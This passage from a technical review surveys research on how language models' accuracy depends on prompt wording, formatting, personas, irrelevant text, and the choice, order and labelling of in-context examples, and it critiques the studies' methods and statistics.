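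Llama-2-70B was more sensitive to both the instructions and the demonstration inputs. With real instructions it scored 84% on implication and 80% on the sentiment of financial news, against 66% and 34% with random words. Replacing the demonstration inputs with unrelated sentences from the web lowered its average from 64.5 to 50.5, while the average of GPT2-xl rose by a point. Replacing the labels with random words brought most models' scores close to zero, as expected when only the original labels count as correct.

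The random-word scores were measured with both kinds of instruction corrupted at once, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the description at the top. Adding only that description to the demonstrations raised the average by 2.3 points for GPT2-xl and 6.8 for Llama-2-70B.

### Random descriptions of the examples

*Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying* (Tang, Wang and Wu, 2024) tested descriptions of the demonstrations themselves. Two models of about 7 billion parameters, XGLM and Alpaca, translated between English and German, French or Russian. Each prompt contained four example translations, chosen in some conditions because they shared words or sentence structure with the sentence to be translated. One heading described the first two examples as having similar words, and another described the last two as having similar syntax.

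Both correct and false headings usually improved the translations. With one selection of examples, XGLM gained more when the two headings were swapped than when they were correct. Headings with random nouns, such as "examples with similar nobody", also helped in most cases and in one case gave Alpaca its largest gain. The layout mattered more than the wording, as XGLM did better than with the plain prompt only when both headings were present.

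This is good evidence that a prompt's layout can help regardless of what its words mean, but it is a weak test of whether models ignore descriptions. The headings describe how the examples were chosen, which would hardly help even a translator who understood them. Tang and colleagues also report no significance tests.

They then tried random-noun headings on nine reasoning and general-knowledge datasets. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the headings matched or improved on the plain prompt in 25 of 27 dataset-model combinations. GPT-3.5, the strongest model they tested, scored about the same with and without the headings. On questions about dates, Llama 2 and Mistral had scored close to zero with the plain prompt, which suggests that part of the gain came from the models giving answers in a usable form.

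### Three explanations and their controls

Irrelevant text can raise a score by changing the form or length of the output. It may lead the model to write a bare label that the parser recognises, or to finish within the output limit. Experimenters can test for this by giving every prompt the same answer format and a generous output limit, and by counting the answers that the parser can't read. They can also score label probabilities, which doesn't require the model to write an answer. If the gain disappears under these conditions, it came from the form or length of the output.

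Choosing the best of many prompts can also produce a gain. Suppose 96 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each is tested on 100 questions. The standard error of each score is 4.9 points, and the best of 96 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best prompt would appear to reach about 72%. Prompts tested on the same questions tend to share their errors, which makes the real inflation smaller. Testing the best prompt on new questions removes the inflation, but the comparison is still unfair if the experimenter tried 96 irrelevant prompts and only one relevant prompt. A fair comparison also needs the average score of unselected irrelevant prompts and an equally large search among relevant ones.

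The remaining possibility is that the text changes which task the model infers. This can be tested with items on which the candidate tasks have opposite answers, like the one about rabbits, because the predictions should move towards the new task's answers. Replacing "thrillers" with "mattresses" is the same control for a domain description.

### Irrelevant prompts found by search

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for prompts that raise accuracy although they have nothing to do with the task. They had a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, write 24 candidates and told it to avoid the benchmark's subject and any advice on solving problems. A filter rejected candidates that contained forbidden words, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. They kept the five candidates with the highest accuracy, had the model write 24 variations on them, and repeated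 this step twice more. One winning prompt for grade-school mathematics casts the model as an archivist who burns a scroll until a single symbol survives. Like the others, it asks for a last line that begins "Final answer:".

Batorski and colleagues tested the winners on seven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. They compared the winners with seven general strategies, such as asking the model to think step by step, and with PromptWizard, a program that searches for a good relevant prompt. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

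| Model | Best general strategy | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for each benchmark | One irrelevant prompt for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

The scores come from questions not used in the search, so lucky scores during the search do not inflate them. However, each irrelevant prompt is the best of up to 96, while each general strategy had only one wording. PromptWizard is a fairer comparison, and on the largest model the irrelevant prompts beat it by five points. The comparison includes neither the bare question nor randomly chosen irrelevant prompts, so it can't show how much the irrelevant prompts improve on the bare question, or whether one chosen at random would improve on it at all.

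Output length probably explains much of the gain on the largest model. The experiments stopped every answer after 256 tokens. Several of the general strategies make a model write more, for example by recalling similar problems first, so it may have reached the limit before giving its answer. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47 and 83% with these strategies and 92% with the irrelevant prompt. The single prompt that worked best for this model across all benchmarks is an instruction to give only the result, without introductions, explanations or justification. This shortens the output, which is relevant to any task with a 256-token limit. Batorski and colleagues point out that their prompts are much shorter than PromptWizard's, but they are comparing the length of the prompts, not the answers.

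Their test with gibberish also suggests that format explains the gains. They searched for prompts made mostly of meaningless strings, with a few English phrases such as "No extra text" and the rule about the final answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these prompts, compared with 54.4% with the readable irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best general strategy. Brevity explains the results on harder mathematics less well. The best prompt for the same model on those problems contains an instruction to describe a scribe at work by candlelight, yet accuracy was 46%, compared with 34% for the best general strategy.

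Some of the prompts are also more relevant than the filter suggests. One for GPQA describes four figures marked A to D, three with broken shadows and one with a solid shadow, and asks for the letter of the one with the solid shadow. It contains no scientific vocabulary, but it is a metaphor for choosing one good option out of four, which a list of forbidden words can't detect.

The clearest sign that models use such metaphors comes from a search for prompts that make a model always choose option A. One of the winning prompts describes a cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. With prompts of this kind, Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when told directly to pick the first answer and only 56.7% with gibberish prompts. In this part of the study, the large gap between the metaphors and the gibberish is evidence that the prompts' meaning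 steered the model, even though it was expressed indirectly.

### Expert personas

Many people begin a prompt with a persona, such as "You are a lawyer". A persona describes who is answering rather than the material, but it can name a field, so experimenters can compare a persona from the right field with one from a wrong field.

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 subjects, using instruction-tuned models from four families. No persona gave significantly better results than using none, and some gave worse results. Personas from the same field as the question had a small advantage over the others, which is consistent with the content having a slight effect.

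Choosing the best persona for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy considerably, but this is a selection effect. If a model had an independent even chance of answering a question correctly under each of the 162 personas, it would almost certainly answer correctly under at least one, whatever the personas' content. When Zheng and colleagues tried to pick the persona in advance, even with classifiers trained for the purpose, they often did no better than picking at random.

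*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert personas more broadly, with nine models and 27 tasks. The personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. With Llama-3.1-70B, moderately specialised experts matched to each question, such as an expert in ancient history, significantly improved accuracy on 37% of tasks. With Gemma-2-27B, very specialised experts reduced accuracy on twice as many tasks as they improved. The paper also compared experts from the exact field, a related field and an unrelated one. Accuracy fell in that order on some tasks, but on many the differences were negligible or inconsistent.

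Irrelevant details sometimes mattered more than expertise. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. This figure overstates the typical loss because it comes from the worst-scoring persona in a group, and the worst of twelve names will score low partly by chance. Still, irrelevant personas often caused statistically significant losses in every model, and attempts to reduce this sensitivity worked only in the largest ones. Both persona studies tested only open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, so these effects may differ in size in current models.

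*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) uses a control that would work for any fixed description. Its prompts include paraphrases of "helpful assistant", which all describe the same persona, so differences between their scores measure only sensitivity to wording. If those scores differed by three points, a two-point gain on legal questions from a lawyer persona would not be evidence that describing legal expertise helps.

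## Sensitivity to template format and instruction wording

Paraphrasing "helpful assistant" shows how much a score varies with wording, but paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing. Changing only punctuation, spacing or capitalization is a stricter test because the words stay the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much such changes affect accuracy in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*.

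### Formats that differ only in punctuation and spacing

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. Its basic unit is a field, with a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields together and number the options in a list. To make a new format, a program keeps the field names and their order and picks new values for everything else. It might write "PASSAGE" for "Passage", a dash for the colon, or "[II]" for "(B)". Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same field names, ignoring capitalization. A few rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as line breaks after the field names but none between the fields.

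These two formats are equivalent. The task is to say which of four types of stereotype a short passage contains.

```
Format 1                 Format 2

passage:<text>           passage <text>
 answer:<label>           answer <label>
```

With label-probability scoring, accuracy was 4.3% in the format with colons and 82.6% in the one without. Random guessing among four labels would be right about 25% of the time, so the colons did more than make the model's answers random. A strong preference for one rare label would produce a score this low, and the string "answer:" similarly led GPT-2 and GPT-3 to give the same answer to every BoolQ question. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked the text that the model generated, the format with colons did better, at 61.2% compared with 33.2%.

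Sclar and colleagues tested several models on 53 tasks, with one or five demonstrations in each prompt. For each task, they sampled ten equivalent formats and computed the spread, the gap between the best and the worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points, the average was about 10, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are out of date.

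Part of any spread between the best and worst formats is sampling error. If ten formats all had a true accuracy of 50% and each were tested on 1,000 questions, the best would still beat the worst by up to about 5 points on average, so a spread of 3 or 4 points is weak evidence of sensitivity. Spread also grows with the number of formats tested. Going from 10 to 20 formats would raise it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, so spreads are comparable only when they come from the same number of formats.

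### Finding the best and worst formats on a budget

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each takes 320,000 runs of the model. Sclar and colleagues' program, FormatSpread, avoids most of these runs by dropping unpromising formats early. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown rewards.

FormatSpread keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy, which narrows as results come in. In each round, it draws one random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on 20 new questions, and updates that format's distribution. A format with poor results seldom gets the highest draw, so it is seldom tested again. After half the budget, FormatSpread looks for the worst format in the same way, starting from the existing results. With 51,200 runs, about a sixth of the number needed to test every format on every question,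 the estimated spread was within 1 point of the true one. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats gave an error of up to 4 points.

The program needs only the model's output, so it also works on models whose weights are not public. Across 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

No formatting detail is always good, because the effect of one detail depends on the others. Sclar and colleagues tested 500 formats on each of 31 tasks and found that the separator after a field name and the style of numbering had the most effect on their own. Capitalization alone almost never predicted accuracy, although on one task changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

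Small changes also don't lead steadily towards better formats. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats, each one change away from the last. Accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps in about 33% of chains, the proportion expected if the three scores came in random order. A person who improves a template by changing one detail at a time can easily get stuck before reaching the best format.

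### Templates that do not carry over

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, tested whether a template that works well in one setup also works well in another, using 21 models and four classification datasets. Their templates have four parts: the text around the input, the text around the label, the separator between the two, and the separator between examples. For film reviews, the label can follow "output:" or "sentiment:", or appear in a sentence such as "It was {}." Combining the options for each part gives 216 templates. These templates are less strictly equivalent than Sclar and colleagues' formats, because "sentiment:" names the task and "output:" does not.

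Voronov and colleagues took 30 templates and found the ten best in each set-up. To compare two set-ups, they divided the number of templates in both top-ten lists by the number in either. Two unrelated lists would share about 3.3 templates on average, for a score of about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which requires about seven shared templates, even though some pairs came from the same family. Adding demonstrations could also change the ranking considerably.

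The scoring method mattered too. Voronov and colleagues compared plain label-probability scoring, contextual calibration, and a "channel" method that ranks labels by the probability of the input given the label. The average overlap between two methods' best templates ranged from 0.23 to 0.54 depending on the dataset, or four to seven shared templates. Good templates therefore carry over between methods somewhat better than chance, but too poorly to rely on. Sclar and colleagues found that formats also carry over poorly between models. If one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56 to 61% of the time, where chance is 50%.

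Researchers often compare prompting methods using a single template and seldom explain how they chose it. Voronov and colleagues tested two methods for selecting demonstrations and found that, averaged over templates, the methods often did worse than random selection. The reported gains may come partly from templates that happened to favor the methods.

A test of a domain description can go wrong in the same way. A template chosen because it works well without the description may work less well with it, which makes the description appear to hurt performance. Experimenters can avoid this by running the prompt with and without the description in the same randomly chosen templates and averaging the differences.

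### Averaging predictions over templates

Voronov and colleagues' remedy, the template ensemble, runs each question through several templates and averages the label probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, T_i)$$

Here $T_i$ is the *i*-th template and *N* is usually five, since larger ensembles brought little further gain. The answer is the label with the highest average. The table gives accuracy in per cent on film reviews with two demonstrations; standard deviations are in brackets.

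| Model | One template | Five templates | One template, calibrated | Five templates, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 65 (17) | 74 (7) | 71 (17) | 89 (1) |
| Falcon 7B | 77 (16) | 81 (0) | 79 (15) | 93 (2) |
| Falcon 40B | 79 (17) | 93 (1) | 87 (13) | 95 (0) |
| Llama 2 13B | 79 (17) | 85 (9) | 88 (9) | 93 (3) |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 (14) | 95 (1) | 88 (13) | 94 (3) |

Calibration alone raised accuracy but left most of the variation between templates. The ensemble removed nearly all of that variation for most models, but it requires five runs per question.

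One bad template that gives extreme probabilities can make the average wrong. Suppose five templates give the label "negative" probabilities of 0.60, 0.58, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.05 for a negative review. The average is 0.48, so the ensemble answers "positive" although four of the five templates were right. A majority vote would get this review right. Voronov and colleagues also tried voting, but it did poorly on tasks with many labels, where votes tend to be split.

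### Varying wording and format together

Rewording an instruction can matter as much as reformatting it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9% with the worst prompt.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of 250 million model predictions, built to study wording and format together. It uses 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 78 datasets and varies five properties of the prompt: 13 wordings of the instruction, 7 separators between options, 6 ways of labelling the options, 6 orders of the options, and either zero or five demonstrations. Together these give 6,552 prompts per question. The models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

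Across these prompts, the accuracy of the model OLMo on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%. That range probably overstates the effect of meaningless changes, because a strong preference for one answer position could produce all of it. One of the six orders always puts the correct option first, so a model that nearly always picks the first option would score close to 100% with that order and close to zero with an order that always puts the correct option elsewhere.

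The average effect of a single property is more informative. Habba and colleagues averaged accuracy for each instruction wording over all the other choices, and the best and worst wordings still differed by 8 points for Mistral 7B. One of the wordings, "The following are multiple-choice questions about {topic}", is a domain description. The collection includes it as one more paraphrase, but it adds information about the topic, so part of any difference in accuracy between it and a wording without the topic could come from that information.

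Habba and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a prompt from limited data. Picking the best value of each property, such as the separator, separately worked better than picking the complete prompt with the highest score. The second method became reliable only after tens of millions of observations. A complete prompt's score rests on few questions, so the top score among thousands is partly luck, while the average for one separator combines results from every prompt that contains it. These averages can lead to a good prompt even if they miss the best one, so the result is compatible with the finding that details of format have no fixed effect.

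Demonstrations narrowed the range of scores, but accuracy with five demonstrations still varied by more than 20 points on the datasets Habba and colleagues plotted. Models got some questions right, and others wrong, in every version of the prompt.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues searched 132,000 prompt variants for words associated with stable results. They found that prompts with higher average performance also had less variable results, which they attributed to technical terms from the task's domain and explicit instructions. This may be partly because accuracies close to 100% have little room to vary. The finding about domain terms is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that adding them to a prompt would make its results more stable.

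### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have usually tested each remedy for format sensitivity on a different set of models and tasks. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested several remedies on the same 52 tasks, using eight models of up to 9 billion parameters and ten formats per task. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two demonstrations.

Batch calibration, which corrects for a model's average prediction over a batch, did best among the methods that need no training. It significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models and raised accuracy in all of them. Template ensembles reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning on examples in varied formats greatly raised accuracy, but it reduced the spread in only one model and increased it in another. It apparently taught the models the tasks without making them insensitive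 to the format.

Batch calibration depends on the labels being about equally common. Otherwise, like contextual calibration, it can remove a correct preference for one label. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of each dataset, batch calibration performed worse than the uncorrected baseline.

Seleznyov and colleagues disagree with Voronov and colleagues about whether ensembles improve accuracy, perhaps partly because they chose different baselines. Voronov and colleagues compared an ensemble with the mean accuracy of single templates, which a few very bad templates pull down. Seleznyov and colleagues used the median, which bad templates hardly affect. When they inspected the ensembles' errors, they found that a single poor format sometimes spoiled the ensemble's average, as in the invented example above.

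They therefore tried majority voting on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two leading models of the time. Voting uses only the text of the answers, so it works without access to probabilities. On ten tasks, it reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with no loss of accuracy. Without voting, the spread on some tasks was 8 to 10 points. These tasks have only a few possible answers, so scattered votes are rarely a problem.

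In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested training methods against larger changes in wording and structure, using base models of up to 8 billion parameters. The simplest method, which uses only one template in each training batch, usually matched or beat methods designed to make a model's responses consistent. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the worst template's score for overlap with the reference answer from 0.210 to 0.363. The gap between the best and worst templates still remained at 40 to 57% of performance across methods.

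### Why equivalent prompts give different probabilities

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a reader are different inputs to the model if their wording or format differs. A colon is a token, and capital letters can change how a word splits into tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates these lists layer by layer. It then computes the probabilities of the next token from the hidden state at the last position. Nothing in this process makes equivalent prompts have the same hidden state. Sclar and colleagues used only the last hidden state to identify which of ten formats a prompt had, with at least 98% accuracy on every task they examined.

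Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, relate differences between hidden states to differences in probability. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the rest of the network gives to the next token *y*. The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)$ is a list of how fast the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the network as a straight-line function near $h_0$:

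$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

The dot means that corresponding numbers are multiplied and the products added up. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such a sum can't exceed the product of the lengths of the two lists. So, as far as the straight-line approximation holds,

$$\left|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\right| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\rVert \times \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

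The first factor is how much a change in the hidden state can change the output, and the second is how far apart the two prompts are. If either were close to zero, rewording the prompt could hardly affect the answer.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank from the early layers to the late ones, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70. The distance grew faster than the gradient shrank, so the bound rose through the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, unlike an image classifier whose middle layers bring images of the same kind of object closer together.

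That contrast is less clear than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled all the lists to length 1 before measuring distances for the image classifier, but they can't have done this for the language models, because a distance of 70 is impossible between lists of length 1. Hidden states in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, which increases the distances between them even if their directions stay equally similar, so this growth may account for some of the apparent dispersal.

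In another experiment, Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt, and ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5 4B, on science questions, the two prompts' log-probabilities for the right answer differed by 2.49 on average before the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters through to 0.73. The difference shrank in all 11 models. This is evidence that the hidden states carry the difference between prompts, but it doesn't single out distance as the cause, because copying one prompt's state into the other would bring their outputs closer under almost any theory.

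### How the bound relates to measured sensitivity

Liu and Chu compared the bound with PromptSensiScore. A question's score is the share of pairs of equivalent templates in which one template leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly with 9 of 12 templates, there are 9 × 3 = 27 such pairs out of 66, so the score is 0.41. PromptSensiScore is the average of these scores over all questions.

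Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong, but each family contains only two or three models, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The result is consistent with their account but doesn't test it strongly.

They also measured how much of the variation in each model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, comes from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. In an earlier study with a similar result, *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) found larger gradients for the tokens of the instruction and layout than for those of the input.

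A template can affect the choice of answer only if it shifts the options relative to each other, so a large effect on log-probabilities does not show that the template matters more than the question in choosing an answer. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation. Suppose a model gives A and B probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 after "Answer:" but 0.03 and 0.01 without it. The log-probability of A falls by 2.3, but label-probability scoring picks A both times. Logits are even less direct evidence, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

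### What the bound does not explain

The bound limits how much the log-probability can change but doesn't determine the actual change, which also depends on the direction in which the hidden state moves. For example, if a hidden state has two numbers and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), rewordings that move the state by (3, 4) and (4, −3) have the same bound of 2.5, because both moves have length 5 and the gradient has length 0.5. But the first changes the log-probability by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, and the second by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The bound therefore doesn't show which of two templates is better, or whether a particular rewording matters. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the bound is also approximate. It relies on a straight-line approximation, which is least reliable when the hidden states are far apart.

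The same caution applies to their ranking of prompt changes by how far they move the hidden state. Typing errors usually moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. This order is plausible because typing errors break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, but a large move doesn't necessarily change the answer.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for more specific causes. They hid different combinations of words in a question and recorded a score *v*, the log-odds of the right answer. The joint effect of two words *a* and *b* is then

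$$I_{ab} = v(a, b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither})$$

which is what the pair adds beyond its separate words. The formula extends to larger groups. One question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs, and the right answer is dogs. When the researchers changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template, the model switched to a wrong option. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The capital letters seem to have disrupted how the model combined the negation with the rest of the question.

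Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important joint effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Some of this instability may come from the method, because the joint effect of four words combines 16 scores, and small changes in each can add up.

A full explanation of sensitivity to wording might need a lot of detail, as a case study of counting shows. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on five wordings of an instruction to count repeated items, where the right answer was 10. The model answered 14 with the original wording, 8 with two others and 10 with the remaining two. Decoding the hidden state entering a late layer as if it were the final hidden state already gave 10 under the original wording, even though the model then answered 14, and under one of the wordings that led to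 the right answer. The study found no single mechanism that accounted for all five wordings.

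## Sensitivity to the choice, order and labels of examples

Equivalent prompts can also differ in which demonstrations they contain and in what order. Changing the labels, however, can change the task. Examples that label every good review "negative" imply a new rule, and a model that follows them is using the content of the prompt.

### Examples that resemble the question

Many systems choose the examples for each question by searching a pool of solved ones for the most similar. Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared this with random choice in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, using four examples per prompt, five models and nine datasets covering 56 languages. Similar examples helped base models most. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, they raised accuracy by 6.6 points for Llama 2 and 4.6 for XGLM. GPT-4's scores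 changed by only −0.8 to +1.9 points across all tests, and GPT-3.5 lost 2.1 points at recognising paraphrases. On two datasets, XGLM did worse with similar examples than with none.

If similar texts usually share a label, a language model may gain from similar examples just by copying the label of the nearest one. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) therefore compares the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a label directly from the same examples.

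Even a correct example can hurt performance. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) attributes this to examples whose inputs are worded unlike the query, which can mislead the model about the kind of decision required. When the prompt has only one example, its label matters too. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), three of four models scored best on all three sentence-pair datasets when one sentence in the example implied the other. The fourth, Mistral, did best with other labels.

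### Swapping the names in the examples

Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, used the same five examples throughout and replaced only the people's names, trying 200 first names at a time. In one case, changing "Jason" to "Douglas" in the solved examples changed the answer to an unrelated question about a bakery from an incorrect 40 loaves to the correct 10.

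The study's main result is that accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +8.0 points for Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. The 8-point gain overstates how much the choice of name matters. It comes from a reasoning task on which the model scored 53.3% with the original names, 61.3% with the best names and 55.9% with the worst. Even the worst names beat the original prompt, so using a single name throughout may have helped, whichever name it was. The 61.3% also comes from a majority vote over the ten best names, and voting can raise accuracy on its own.

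These figures also come from prompts with new names in both the question and the examples. Changing the names only in the examples had a smaller effect, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, even changing both moved test accuracy by less than a point. Goodarzi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how common the names are, how many tokens they use and how probable they make the prompt, but found none.

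### The same examples in a different order

The order of the examples doesn't affect an ideal Bayesian predictor that treats them as independent. It multiplies the probabilities of the examples under each possible task, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors.

The order of the examples in a prompt can greatly change a language model's accuracy. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four labelled film-review sentences on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. The largest GPT-3 was stable on this task, with a mean accuracy of 93.9% and a standard deviation of 0.6. It was less stable when classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with a mean of 71.2% and a standard deviation of 7.3.

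Good orders did not carry over to other models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion one. Between GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters, the rank correlation of the 24 orders was 0.05, so an order's rank on one model barely predicted its rank on the other. The pattern of labels, such as both positives before both negatives, did not carry over either.

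In most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label, as recency bias would lead one to expect. Contextual calibration raised accuracy a lot but left large differences between orders. Lu and colleagues therefore developed a way to choose an order without labelled data. The model first writes new inputs of its own. Each order is then scored by how evenly the model's predictions for those inputs are spread over the labels, using the entropy

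$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of inputs that receive label *v*. With two labels, an even split gives 0.69 and a split of 95 to 5 gives 0.20. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the orders with the highest entropy averaged 81.8% on film reviews, compared with 66.8% for all orders. Like batch calibration, the method assumes that the labels are about equally common.

Order still matters in newer models, though much less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on open models of up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points between orders of the same set and 2.3 points between sets, though GPT-5 nano's accuracy varied slightly more with order than with the choice of examples. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap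 of about 8 points between the best and worst of 24 orders, whereas Lu and colleagues found gaps of over 35 points. Some of the variation in the newer models is chance, because each score is based on only 500 questions.

Li and colleagues could find a good order using about 250 labelled questions. But the best order for GSM8K did no better than an average order on MATH, a harder set of problems, and vice versa.

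Drawing new examples for every test question keeps the score from depending on one unusually good or bad set. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, did this with text-davinci-002, using five examples per prompt and three random seeds. Average accuracy for the three seeds was 79.6%, 78.6% and 78.9%.

### Random labels

Experimenters can also keep the examples and change their labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, giving each of 16 examples a label drawn at random from the permitted ones. They tested six models of up to 175 billion parameters, each with two scoring methods, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels usually lowered performance by no more than 5 points, and the models still performed better with randomly labelled examples than with no examples.

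Min and colleagues then changed other features of the examples. The last two rows show the further loss relative to random labels.

| Change to the examples | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the permitted set | 0–5 |
| Inputs replaced by sentences from an unrelated source | 3–16 in most set-ups |
| Labels replaced by random English words | 5–16 with ordinary label-probability scoring |

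Most of the benefit therefore came from showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out. The labels did matter in some cases. GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10% when every label was wrong.

### Flipped labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels, so that "positive" became "negative" and vice versa. The test questions kept their true labels, so accuracy below 50% means the model followed the reversed rule. With all labels flipped, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, and GPT-3's fell only to chance.

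Another experiment replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so that models couldn't rely on the labels' meanings. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one implication task, the base model PaLM stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but did well with 540 billion.

The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter PaLM beat its base version by 9.6 points with "foo" and "bar" as labels, but no tuned version scored below chance with flipped labels, whereas a base version fell to 31%. Tuning apparently made the models better at learning new labels but more reliant on the usual meanings of familiar ones. This may not hold for instruction tuning in general, since text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and followed flipped labels closely.

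### How both results can hold

Random and flipped labels provide different evidence about what the labels mean. Suppose an ideal predictor starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the reverse, and expects each label to fit the true rule with probability 0.9. Each correct label then multiplies the odds by 9, and each wrong one divides them by 9. On average, eight of 16 random labels are correct, which would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1. Flipped labels are all evidence against the usual meaning. After three, the odds are 1.4 to 1 in favor of the usual meaning, and after four they are 6.6 to 1 in favor of the reverse.

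The predictor might also assign some probability to the labels being random. This would make it less confident but no less accurate, because random labels are equally likely to be either answer, so its prediction would still depend on the labels' usual meaning. A small drop in accuracy from random labels therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the link between inputs and labels, because we would expect the same from a model that uses this link but already has a strong expectation about it.

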